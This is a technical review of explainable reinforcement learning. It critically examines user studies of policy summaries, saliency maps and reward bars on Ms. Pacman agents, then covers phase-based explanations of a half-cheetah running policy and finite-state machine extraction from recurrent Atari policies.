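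The highest-scoring states may all be alike. Suppose a two-clip summary contains an escape from a ghost (score 75) and a dash for a power pill (score 20). If another escape from the same corner scores 80, HIGHLIGHTS drops the power-pill clip and shows two escapes. The diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one if the new score is higher, so the second escape would replace the first and the power-pill clip would stay.

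Huber and colleagues adapted both steps to their DQN agents for Ms. Pacman. Two of their three agents were biased against certain actions, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. The researchers therefore scored each state's importance by the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. This score can fail in Ms. Pacman because some of the nine actions, such as "left" and "up-left", often have the same effect. If those two are both worth 80 and every other action is worth 5, the score is 0, although a wrong move would be disastrous. For diversity, the researchers went through 10,000 recorded steps in order of importance and skipped states whose pixels were too similar to those of states already chosen.

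Both scores depend on the agent's estimates, so HIGHLIGHTS can miss dangers that the agent has not learned about. If a network does not associate ghosts with any loss, its Q-values may be nearly equal just before a ghost catches Pac-Man, and the summary would leave that moment out.

### Three agents and four groups

The researchers trained three agents with different rewards. The regular agent learned from the normal game score. The power pill agent earned rewards only for power pills, which briefly let Pac-Man eat the ghosts. The fear-ghosts agent learned from the normal score but lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

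The 133 participants, recruited online, were split into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw summaries made of clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other two saw summaries made of clips around randomly selected moments. Each summary contained five clips of about three seconds. In each pair of groups, one also saw a saliency map in green over the video.

The maps came from a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps the highlighted areas small by following only the strongest contribution through most of the convolutional layers. They had two weaknesses as explanations of an action. Randomising the network's last layers changed them too little, so they hardly distinguished one action from another. The agents also chose an action only every fourth frame, and the researchers blended successive maps to reduce flicker, so most of the highlighted frames showed a mixture of maps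 instead of the map for one decision.

In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy in their own words and chose up to three objects that they thought mattered most to it. Two of the researchers had decided in advance how to score the objects. Participants gained a point for an object connected to the agent's goal and a point for Pac-Man, because the researchers considered his position a source of information for every agent. They lost half a point or a full point for other objects.

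In the second task, participants saw two agents at a time and chose one to play for them. They received a bonus if they picked the agent with the higher score. Huber and colleagues used this choice to measure appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what an agent can do. After each task, participants rated their satisfaction with the explanations.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score (all three agents) | Chose the better agent | Satisfaction after first task (out of 5) |
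|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

### What the clips added and what the maps added

Huber and colleagues report effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations. This measure pairs every member of one group with every member of another, then takes the share of pairs in which the first group's member did better minus the share in which the second group's member did. For the object score, the effect of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was 0.34 without maps and 0.58 with them. For choosing the better agent, it was 0.30 without maps and a non-significant 0.13 with them. People were more satisfied with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips after the first task (0.29 and 0.27), but not significantly so after the second.

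Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve any of these results. The improvements closest to significance were in the choice of agent by people who saw random clips (p = 0.062, effect size 0.21) and in the written descriptions by people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088, effect size 0.195).

The maps may also have done harm. Among people who saw random clips, the object score was half as high with maps as without. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for a decline would have given about 0.035. With so many comparisons, this could be chance, but the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for either of the two gains.

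Participants also learned different things from clips and maps. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more likely to identify an agent's goal, such as eating power pills or blue ghosts. Those who saw maps were more likely to write that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man. This second finding may be partly circular, because the researchers may have learned from saliency maps that the agents relied on Pac-Man's position. If so, participants got credit for repeating what the maps showed.

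Most participants who saw the maps did not mention them when justifying their answers. In pilot studies, some people mistook spread-out highlights for a sign of a good agent that considered more information, when the agent had not yet learned which information mattered. Participants with advanced AI experience chose the better agent more often with maps than without, but each group had only four or five of them.

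### Maps, reward bars or both

A reward bar chart gives people another kind of information about a single action. It splits the action's Q-value into one part for each type of reward c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

In a driving task, one bar might show the reward expected from speed and another the penalty expected from crashes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared these bars with saliency maps. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of the map. Participants first predicted its choice, then saw what it did along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

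| Comparison of description scores | F statistic | p | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 6.45 | 0.012 | 5% |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 3.00 | 0.086 | 2% |

The last column is calculated from the F statistics and the group sizes. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both the maps and the bars to do significantly better than the group with neither. But they do not report a direct comparison between the group with both and the group with only the bars, so the maps may have added little.

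Some of the benefit may also have come from the instructions, which introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. A more convincing result is that everyone who noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates had seen the bars, though there were only eight of them. The flaw was that the agent expected large penalties for harming its allies, even when it was attacking enemies and would not go on to attack an ally unless it had to.

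Better descriptions did not lead to more accurate predictions. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's choice least accurately, and the group with neither predicted it most accurately. At two others, no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. No group improved over the session. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, and some of its members complained that the information was confusing.

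In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the saliency maps of the 2021 study with reward bars. They asked 127 people about driving agents and 159 about Ms. Pacman agents. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. The bars significantly improved their answers in both environments, while HIGHLIGHTS did so only in Ms. Pacman.

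This test favours the bars, because they show almost exactly the information participants were asked for. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. The groups with bars also saw still images instead of the videos shown to the other groups. At most 31% of any group recognised that one Ms. Pacman agent slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers.

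### Guessing what an agent is after

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared explanations of one action with explanations that cover later timesteps in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pacman agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw all four kinds of explanation and used each kind to answer four questions about which goal an agent had. Guessing among the four goals would give 25% accuracy.

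| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of the agent acting from a similar state during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of rewards expected over the next 40 timesteps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the clip, but with the description they identified the goal only about half as often. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating, but their accuracy with it was the second highest. With saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only about 24% of those answers were correct.

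Asking people to infer an agent's goal puts single-timestep explanations at a disadvantage. If Pac-Man moves left, towards some dots and away from a ghost, the move fits both "eat dots" and "survive". Even a perfectly accurate saliency map of that decision might not show which goal the agent has. The result therefore shows only that people could not infer goals from SARFA's maps, which may still have been accurate about the actions.

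Covering later timesteps was not enough for people to reliably identify an agent's goal either. In 50.5% of cases, people who saw the reward forecast identified the agent that was trying to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better than chance. The clip was more useful because it showed what the agent did, but people who saw it still often mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunted ghosts.

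### Satisfied, but not better informed

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that ratings of confidence or understanding measure only people's opinions of an explanation. It recommends tasks with correct answers, such as predicting the agent's next action or identifying its goal. These tasks don't suit every explanation, though. An explanation that states the next action would give away the answer to a prediction task, and predicting one action may require little understanding of a plan of hundreds of actions.

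Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, found that people can judge an update more accurately without being more satisfied. Their 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, and most then decided whether to keep an updated policy. One group watched the old and new policies on the board where they had given their corrections. Another watched them on a board chosen to maximise the difference in score. When the update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, the second group judged it correctly 72.7% of the time and the first group 42.0%. Their average satisfaction was nearly the same, at 4.90 and 4.98.

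The first group gave higher ratings for how well the clips showed the effect of their feedback. Seeing the same board did make them better at judging whether the agent had improved there. For updates that helped, they were right about that board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the second group. The best clip therefore depends on whether someone wants to know about one situation or the policy in general.

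Understanding and satisfaction can also rise together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations were better at identifying why an agent had failed and were significantly more satisfied. In one of three scenarios, 86% found the cause, compared with 33% of those without explanations. A study that measured only satisfaction would not show whether people understood more or only felt that they did. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Huber draws together the studies of saliency maps, reward bars and counterfactual states, and concludes that satisfaction is still lacking.

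Qian and colleagues showed people paired clips of a network and its surrogate and asked them to rate their trust in each. They call this a trust calibration task, but testing calibration would also require comparing the ratings with how well each policy plays, as Huber and colleagues did through the bonus in their second task.

### Convincing explanations that are false

None of these outcomes measures how faithful an explanation is to the policy. As with the chess puzzles, hand-drawn highlights could help people find the right answer, and a faithful map could mislead them. Huber and colleagues point out that their agents may not have attended to the objects that corresponded to the agents' goals, at least not as a person would.

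None of the comparisons of maps with clips or reward bars included a control group that saw maps from a network with random weights, presented in the same way as the real ones. Such a group could help show whether real maps inform people about the policy. If it did as well as the people with real maps, the benefit could not come from information about the trained policy.

Clips avoid part of this problem because they record what an agent did. The choice of clips can still mislead, since an agent that handles five critical moments well may play badly the rest of the time. The clips that Towers and colleagues used came from training, so an earlier version of the policy may have produced some of them. Clips also don't show which information the agent used, such as whether it relied on the ball or the opponent's paddle in Pong.

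## A running robot whose decisions depend on the phase of its stride

A clip of a running robot shows its stride, but not which joint angles and speeds the policy responds to, and these may change several times within one stride. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) studied the half-cheetah, a simulated robot with a front leg and a back leg that runs in two dimensions. Biomechanics divides a stride into phases, such as stance, when a foot is on the ground, and swing, when it moves through the air. Yasui and colleagues looked for phases of this kind in the robot's motion, then explained the policy's actions separately for each one.

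### Single timesteps and whole episodes

Yasui and colleagues object that attribution methods such as saliency maps explain one timestep at a time and so have difficulty capturing continuous motion. They add that averaging over a whole episode dilutes the influence of an input that matters only briefly.

A series of single-timestep attributions can still show how importance changes during a stride. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) computed attributions at every timestep for a simulated four-legged robot. When it trotted or bounded, the most important input alternated between joint positions and body speed within each stride. They then trained new policies with only four of the nine kinds of input, which reached 93.7% to 99.1% of the original performance. The four inputs are therefore enough to learn the task, but the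 original policies may not have relied on them. The new policies also started training from different poses, which may have helped.

The complaint about averages is aimed at *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* (Acero and Li, 2024). Acero and Li copied the policies for four gaits into additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. They pooled all timesteps, so each input has one curve for the whole stride. But the inputs included a variable that tracks the robot's progress through the gait. On its own, this variable can only raise or lower the output in a given phase. Changing how much another input counts requires a term that combines the two, which some of Acero and Li's models allowed.

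Grouping an agent's states into recognisable situations is an older idea. Zahavy and colleagues recorded the 512 activations in a DQN's last hidden layer for each game state, reduced them to a two-dimensional map and looked for clusters. In Breakout, they found separate clusters for digging the tunnel and for keeping the ball above the bricks. Yasui and colleagues write that this clustering did not explicitly consider transitions over time, but Zahavy's group did consider them in related work. In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) automatically linked clusters into a directed graph. In an extended version of their study, Zahavy and colleagues also used each state's neighbours in time to assign it to a cluster.

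They also tested whether the graph could predict failure. They estimated one set of transition probabilities from high-scoring games and another from low-scoring ones, then flagged a new game once its transitions looked more like the low-scoring set. The games they never flagged beat the overall average score by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pac-Man.

### From 5,000 states to ten phases

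Each timestep of the simulated robot lasts 0.05 seconds, according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* documentation. The policy receives 17 numbers: the body's height and pitch (how far it tilts forwards or backwards), six joint angles, and nine velocities. It outputs six torques, one for each joint. The reward is the forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques.

Yasui and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers and no memory, using TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. Its average return was 9,668, which is close to what other researchers have achieved with TD3. They then analysed the finished policy in four steps:

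1. Record five episodes of 1,000 timesteps each.
2. Use an algorithm called UMAP to reduce the 17 numbers for each state to two, so that similar states lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into K clusters by repeatedly merging the groups whose merger adds the least spread. Do this for every K from 2 to 20.
4. Keep the K for which the current cluster best predicts the next one.

The measure of predictability is the transition entropy. If pᵢⱼ is the share of states in cluster i that are followed by a state in cluster j, the entropy of cluster i is

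Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ

The overall score is the average of these values, weighted by the number of states in each cluster. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A cluster that always leads to the same next cluster has an entropy of 0, and one with two equally likely successors has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Ten clusters gave the lowest score, and Yasui and colleagues call these clusters phases. The entropies below follow from their published transition counts. The last column, R², measures the fit of the models described later.

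| Phase | States | Most common next phase | Entropy (nats) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: in the air, legs extended | 764 | 1 (74%) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1: front leg lands | 622 | 2 (98%) | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 2: back leg pulls in | 645 | 3 (95%) | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3: back leg pulls in further | 621 | 4 (98%) | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 4: body leans back | 615 | 5 (87%) | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 5: rises into the air | 546 | 0 (51%) or 6 (45%) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
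| 6: in the air, leaning further back | 260 | 7 (79%) | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 7: back leg or both legs land | 251 | 8 (99.6%) | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 8: rises again | 324 | 9 (92%) | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 9: continues to rise | 352 | 0 (76%) | 0.71 | 0.82 |

In phase 5, 276 of the 546 states lead to phase 0 and 244 lead to phase 6. These two transitions contribute 0.345 and 0.360 nats to the entropy of the next phase, and the other 26 states add 0.16, for a total of 0.87. In phase 7, 250 of the 251 states lead to phase 8, so the entropy is only 0.03. The weighted average over all ten phases is 0.42 nats, compared with 2.30 if every phase were equally likely to come next.

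Phase 0 has almost as much entropy as phase 5, although Yasui and colleagues describe only phase 5 as a branch. About half of the uncertainty in phase 0 is about when the robot will leave it, because 137 of the states in phase 0 are followed by another state in the same phase. If we count only transitions to other phases, the entropy of phase 0 falls to 0.40, while that of phase 5 barely changes, at 0.84.

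These phases are much shorter than stance or swing. Only about 5% of timesteps are followed by another in the same phase, so a phase typically lasts one timestep, or a twentieth of a second. The paper describes a constraint that encourages consecutive states to share a cluster, but time affects only the choice of K, not the clustering itself.

### A short stride and a long one

The robot has two main cycles. The short one takes about 0.3 seconds and goes through phases 0 to 5, then back to phase 0. The long one takes about 0.5 seconds. It continues from phase 5 through phases 6 to 9 before returning to phase 0, and includes a second landing.

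Yasui and colleagues first present the branch as evidence of a flexible control structure that selects different sequences of actions under different conditions. Later they say that phases 6 to 9 appear to occur when the agent fails to get from phase 5 back to phase 0. The long cycle could therefore be a useful second gait or a recovery from a poor jump. Comparing the robot's forward speed in the two cycles would help to decide which, but they do not report this comparison.

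A TD3 policy gives one action for each state, so the branch doesn't mean that the policy acts at random either. The only randomness that Gymnasium describes is in the starting position and velocities. Unless the researchers added noise to the actions, the exact state in phase 5 determines which phase comes next. The 0.87 nats measure the uncertainty of someone who knows only the current phase. Splitting phase 5 in two would remove that uncertainty, but the branch would move back to phase 4 unless phase 4 could be split in the same way.

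### Other robots and other clusterings

Clusters that are too broad can also produce low transition entropy. If a robot switched between two clusters once every 100 timesteps on average, the entropy would be only 0.06 nats, even if each cluster mixed many different movements. If it switched every four timesteps on average, the entropy would be 0.56 nats. The half-cheetah's strides last only about six to ten timesteps, so merging phases would not have lowered the score much, if at all. This may be why the criterion gave a sensible result here.

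Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*. They report that the original method did not give consistent phases for two other simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. They also point out that clustering by state alone may merge similar postures that lead to different movements.

Their new method groups timesteps by the current state and action together with the next state and action. It also replaces entropy with a score that rewards leaving a phase and usually going to the same next one:

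C = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − pᵢᵢ) maxⱼ pᵢⱼ, where j ≠ i

Here wᵢ is the share of timesteps in phase i, and pᵢᵢ is the share of those timesteps after which the robot stays in phase i. Averaged over ten random seeds, the new method raised C from 0.775 to 0.846 for the half-cheetah, from 0.174 to 0.462 for Ant, and from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D.

Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the new method uses C to choose the number of clusters. The data for neighbouring timesteps also overlap, since the "next state" of one timestep is the "current state" of the following one. Walker2D's gait could be regular despite its very low score. If a robot stayed in each phase for about 6.6 timesteps and always moved on to the same next phase, C would still be only 0.023.

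The original method found an average of 8.0 phases for the half-cheetah, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the count of ten phases is not a stable property of the task. The follow-up did not repeat the analysis of the policy's actions within each phase, so those results still come from one policy in one environment.

### An additive model for each phase

To explain the actions, Yasui and colleagues fitted an Explainable Boosting Machine to the states and torques in each phase. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation for a library that implements this kind of model, describes it as a sum of separate functions, each of which works as a lookup table for one input. For one torque a, the version used here is

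a = b + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f₁₇(s₁₇)

where s₁ to s₁₇ are the policy's inputs and b is a constant. Ten phases and six torques require 60 such models. A reader can look up how much each input adds to or subtracts from a torque. However, in this version the effect of one input can't depend on the value of another within the same phase.

Yasui and colleagues summarised the models with heatmaps showing each input's average absolute contribution to each torque. In phase 0, when the robot is in the air, the body's height and vertical speed strongly influence the torques, as one might expect before a landing. In phase 1, when the front leg lands, the angle of the front thigh matters more, and the strongest effects are on the front foot.

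The R² values in the table give the share of the variation in torque that the models reproduce. In phase 1, the models miss 39% of it. Yasui and colleagues attribute this gap to sudden forces at impact and argue that an explanation only needs to capture the policy's general tendencies. They cite the emphasis on the front leg as support, but that emphasis comes from the model whose accuracy is in question, and it shows only that the explanation is plausible.

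Acero and Li tested their copies by letting them control the robot. Their additive models, with R² values between 0.96 and 0.99, ran for full episodes and earned slightly more reward than the networks. Their symbolic formulas, with R² values between 0.66 and 0.73, kept the robot going for no more than a couple of gait cycles. Yasui and colleagues report no such test, although many of their phase models have R² values in that lower range.

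The two sets of values are not directly comparable, because fitting each phase separately makes a high R² harder to achieve. Suppose a torque averages 0.8 in one phase and −0.8 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each. A model that outputs the average for the current phase has an R² of 0.94 over both phases together, but 0 within each one. The half-cheetah's lower values could therefore be due to a stricter test rather than worse models.

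### What pitch velocity does at the branch

To explain the branch, Yasui and colleagues fitted one set of models to the phase 5 states that led to phase 0 and another to those that led to phase 6. The pitch angle and the front thigh angle were important in both sets, but the pitch velocity (how fast the body rotates forwards or backwards) contributed much more to the torques before phase 6 than before phase 0. They conclude that the policy switches between the two cycles by adjusting its control to this rotation.

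They add that an average over whole episodes would probably have missed this, since pitch velocity matters only in phase 5. Averaging can dilute a brief influence in this way. If an input contributed 0.5 to a torque in the 244 states before phase 6 and 0.05 in all the others, its average over 5,000 states would be only 0.07. But their heatmaps also show pitch velocity strongly influencing the front foot in phase 2 and the front shin in phase 4. Those phases contain a quarter of the states, so pitch velocity is a poor example of an input that averaging would hide. They do not report a whole-episode analysis of the same policy, which would have settled the question.

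An input can also contribute more without the policy responding to it more strongly. InterpretML's *Group Importances* defines an input's importance as its average absolute contribution over the training data, so an input that varies more can score higher under the same policy. In the pole example, the angular velocity always contributes 0.5 times its value to the policy's score. If velocities are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the average absolute contribution is 0.025. If they are spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, it is 0.1. Pitch velocity may simply vary more among the states that lead to phase 6.

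The difference may also reflect physics rather than a decision by the policy. The next phase is usually the cluster that contains the robot's state 0.05 seconds later, and a body rotating backwards will tend to lean further back almost whatever the legs do. Sorting the states by their next phase would then separate them by pitch velocity even if the policy ignored it.

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by taking a recorded phase 5 state and changing only its pitch velocity. Comparing the policy's torques before and after the change would show whether the policy responds to pitch velocity. Running the simulator from the changed state, once with the new torques and once with the original ones, would show how much that response affects what happens next. If phase 6 followed in both runs, the body's motion would be enough to explain the branch. Yasui and colleagues report no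 such intervention.

### Whether the network represents the phases

Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy has internally acquired a phase structure, but they clustered the states of the robot's body, not the network's activations. The policy has no memory, so its actions can depend on the phase only through the body's current state. The order of the phases results from the closed loop between the policy and the robot.

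The shaking cart shows how phases can arise without the policy representing them. The policy computes the same weighted sum every time, yet clustering the cart's states would give two phases, one for pushes to the left and one for pushes to the right, that always alternate, with a transition entropy of 0.

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies on a standard set of simulated locomotion tasks and matched the sample efficiency of the best methods of the time. A linear policy gives each input the same weight throughout the stride, so differences between its heatmaps could not come from changes in its rule. A runner with such a policy would therefore be a useful comparison for the phase analysis.

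An even stricter comparison would use a controller that receives no information about the body. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which an oscillator sets each joint's target position from time alone, and a simple low-level controller converts the targets into torques. On the half-cheetah, it reached a return of 2,400, or 4,003 with three times the training budget, compared with 10,538 for a standard learning algorithm. Since the joints follow their targets, an additive model could probably predict those targets from the state of the body. Its heatmap would then mark parts of that state as important, even though the oscillators don't receive it.

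Showing that a network represents phases would require evidence from inside the network. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) reports a neuron in a half-cheetah policy whose activity roughly distinguishes stance from flight. This is only suggestive, because in a regular gait almost anything computed from the body's state will repeat with each stride. A stronger test would alter the neuron and check whether the robot's timing changes as expected. Hilton and colleagues ran this kind of test when they made an agent blind to buzzsaws.

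Researchers can also build the phases into the policy. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) combines a small number of simple experts, each tied to a typical state, into one policy. The half-cheetah needs only four experts, and the order in which they activate shows how the gait divides into parts. These phases are part of the computation that produces the actions, so researchers don't have to infer them from the robot's movements.

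### Single-timestep models in a temporal frame

Each phase model explains a single timestep. It takes the current state and divides a torque among the inputs, and the phase label also depends on the current state. The transition graph adds information about time by showing what usually happens before and after. For example, a reader can see that a torque on the front foot comes just as the front leg lands and that the back leg will probably pull in next.

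Choosing between the two sets of models for the branch requires knowing which phase came next. The models can therefore help someone review a recorded stride, but anyone who stops the robot in phase 5 has to predict the next state to tell which set applies.

The phase labels would be just as useful without the additive models. The policy is a differentiable network, so a researcher could compute attributions from it directly at every timestep, as Yu and colleagues did, and average them within each phase. This would keep the breakdown by phase and avoid the errors of the additive models, which do not account for up to 39% of the variation in the torques.

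## Policies with memory: loops and finite-state machines

The half-cheetah's policy had no memory, so its observation at each moment fixed its action. A recurrent policy also has a hidden state h, which it updates at every timestep:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), aₜ = π(hₜ)

Here oₜ is the current observation. If an agent receives the same frame twice but has a different hidden state each time, it can take different actions. An explanation that refers only to the frame can't account for the difference.

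### A lamp at the start of a corridor

An invented example shows what each kind of explanation would miss. An agent walks down a corridor and has to turn at the junction, which it reaches on the eighth step. On the first step it passes a lamp, which is green if the reward lies to the left and red if it lies to the right. The policy's memory is a single number,

hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + lampₜ,

where the lamp input is 1 for green, −1 for red and 0 when there is no lamp. At the junction, the agent turns left if h is above 0 and right otherwise. After a green lamp, h starts at 1 and has shrunk to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, by the eighth step. After a red lamp it is −0.48. The view of the junction is the same in both cases.

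A saliency map of that view would also be the same. The slope of h with respect to the lamp input is 1 whichever way the agent turns, and multiplying that slope by the input's value gives 0 because there is no lamp at the junction. A blur-based map might highlight the junction walls, because without them the agent would have kept walking, but that doesn't explain why it turned left rather than right.

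With the memory held fixed, a counterfactual frame would show a red lamp at the junction. The agent would have turned right if it had seen a bright enough red lamp there, but no such lamp exists, and this explanation leaves out the green lamp that the agent saw.

A decision tree without memory must output the same turn every time it receives the junction frame. If green and red lamps are equally common, it is wrong in half the episodes. Its fidelity is still 93.75%, because it matches the policy on all seven walking steps and on half of the turns.

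A single-timestep explanation may refer to the hidden state, since its definition counts that state as part of the input. For this policy, it would correctly attribute the whole choice of direction to h. But a reader who learns that h was 0.48 still doesn't know about the lamp. Real hidden states have dozens or hundreds of unlabelled numbers. Shrinking them all by 1%, as in the test on Atari agents, shows at most when memory matters.

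### Following the gradient into the past

One remedy is to carry the saliency calculation back through the memory. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) computes the gradient of the current Q-values with respect to each earlier frame, which gives one map per past frame. This method needs the whole sequence of observations, so the explanation no longer rests on a single timestep.

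In the lamp example, the gradient is misleading because it ranks the only informative frame last. The slope of the final h is 0.48 for the frame with the lamp, 0.53 for the next frame and 1 for the junction. Multiplying each slope by that frame's lamp input picks out the right frame, because the input is 0 everywhere else. Turning the lamp red and replaying the later frames, as in the test suggested for the Pong agent's memory, would also identify it.

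*Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) condenses such gradients into the average number of steps that a policy looks back, with each past observation weighted by its gradient. For the turn at the junction, this kind of average is about 3 steps, although the lamp was 7 steps back. The paper's tests include a task in which the agent must repeat the observation from exactly k steps earlier. The measure generally rises with k, but for k = 1 it averaged between 8.4 and 12.3 steps across four types of network.

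Their more convincing evidence comes from a test in which they limited the memory by rebuilding the hidden state at every step from only the most recent observations. When k was 10, a network scored 0.98 out of 1 with the last 18 observations, but 0.05 with the last 9, which left out the observation it needed.

Memory can also affect actions when the task doesn't require it. Wang and colleagues trained agents on games in which the current frame shows everything relevant, and found that frames from the first two-thirds of an episode influenced the Q-values. Adding noise to a single past frame could change the agent's choices long afterwards. So even in a fully visible game, a saliency map of the current frame may omit part of the cause of an action.

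### From a network to a state machine

Gradients show which past frames mattered, but not what the policy remembered from them. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, tried to expose the contents of memory by turning the policy into a Moore machine. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, an action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation.

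Five states are enough for the lamp policy. The machine starts in a state for walking before any lamp has appeared. A green lamp moves it to a second walking state and a red lamp to a third. It stays in that state until the junction moves it to "turn left" or "turn right". The machine's path over time then explains a left turn. The green lamp moved it to the second walking state, and the junction moved it from there to "turn left".

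Koul and colleagues extract such a machine from a trained network in five steps:

1. Run the policy and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each frame.
2. Train two autoencoders, one to compress and restore the hidden states and one to do the same for the features. Each unit of their codes can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the network, so that all information about the past and the present passes through these codes. If the score drops, train the network further to match the original action probabilities.
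4. Run the new network and list every transition between codes. Each distinct memory code becomes a state of the machine.
5. Merge states and observations wherever this leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged.

In the second step, units with the usual tanh activation would rarely take the middle value, because tanh is steep around 0. Koul and colleagues instead use 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat at 0.

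They first tested the method on small tasks for which the minimal finite-state machine was known. In one, the current observation was enough to choose the action. In another, the observations were useless and the agent had to count timesteps. The third required both. The method recovered the correct minimal machine in 11 of 12 runs.

They then applied it to six Atari games, using recurrent policies with 32 memory units. The table shows the results for codes with 64 units for memory and 100 for observations.

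| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States, before and after merging | Observations, before and after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 → 4 | 374 → 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 → 33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 → 8 | 1,502 → 29 |

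A code of 64 three-valued units has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but Pong used only 380. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine goes through a fixed opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions, whatever is on the screen. Koul and colleagues point out that this is hard to notice by watching the agent play. A saliency map would be a poor guide to such a policy, since it can always highlight the highest-scoring pixels, even when all the scores are low.

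Breakout shows a weakness of the method. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the agent must press the fire button to continue. This situation is rare in the recordings, so the autoencoders reconstructed it badly and the machine never pressed the button.

In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same state regardless of the current one. Koul and colleagues conclude that the policy needs no memory, but the counts before merging suggest a weaker conclusion. There were 374 observation codes for 380 states, so almost every moment of play had its own code. A table from observations to actions could therefore reproduce the recorded games even if the network relied heavily on memory. The evidence for Bowling is better, because every frame received the same code before any merging and the score was still 60.

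### Branches that make no difference

Merging a machine's states preserves its behaviour but can make the states impossible to interpret. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that a single state in a merged Ms. Pacman machine covered the start of the game, a close encounter with a ghost and a nearly empty maze, so knowing that the policy was in that state tells the reader very little.

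They therefore went back to the unmerged machines and simplified only the drawing. For example, a long chain of states without branches becomes one arrow. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. The simplified drawing of a Pong machine with 384 states had one decision point, which the agent passed once per round before entering one of three loops.

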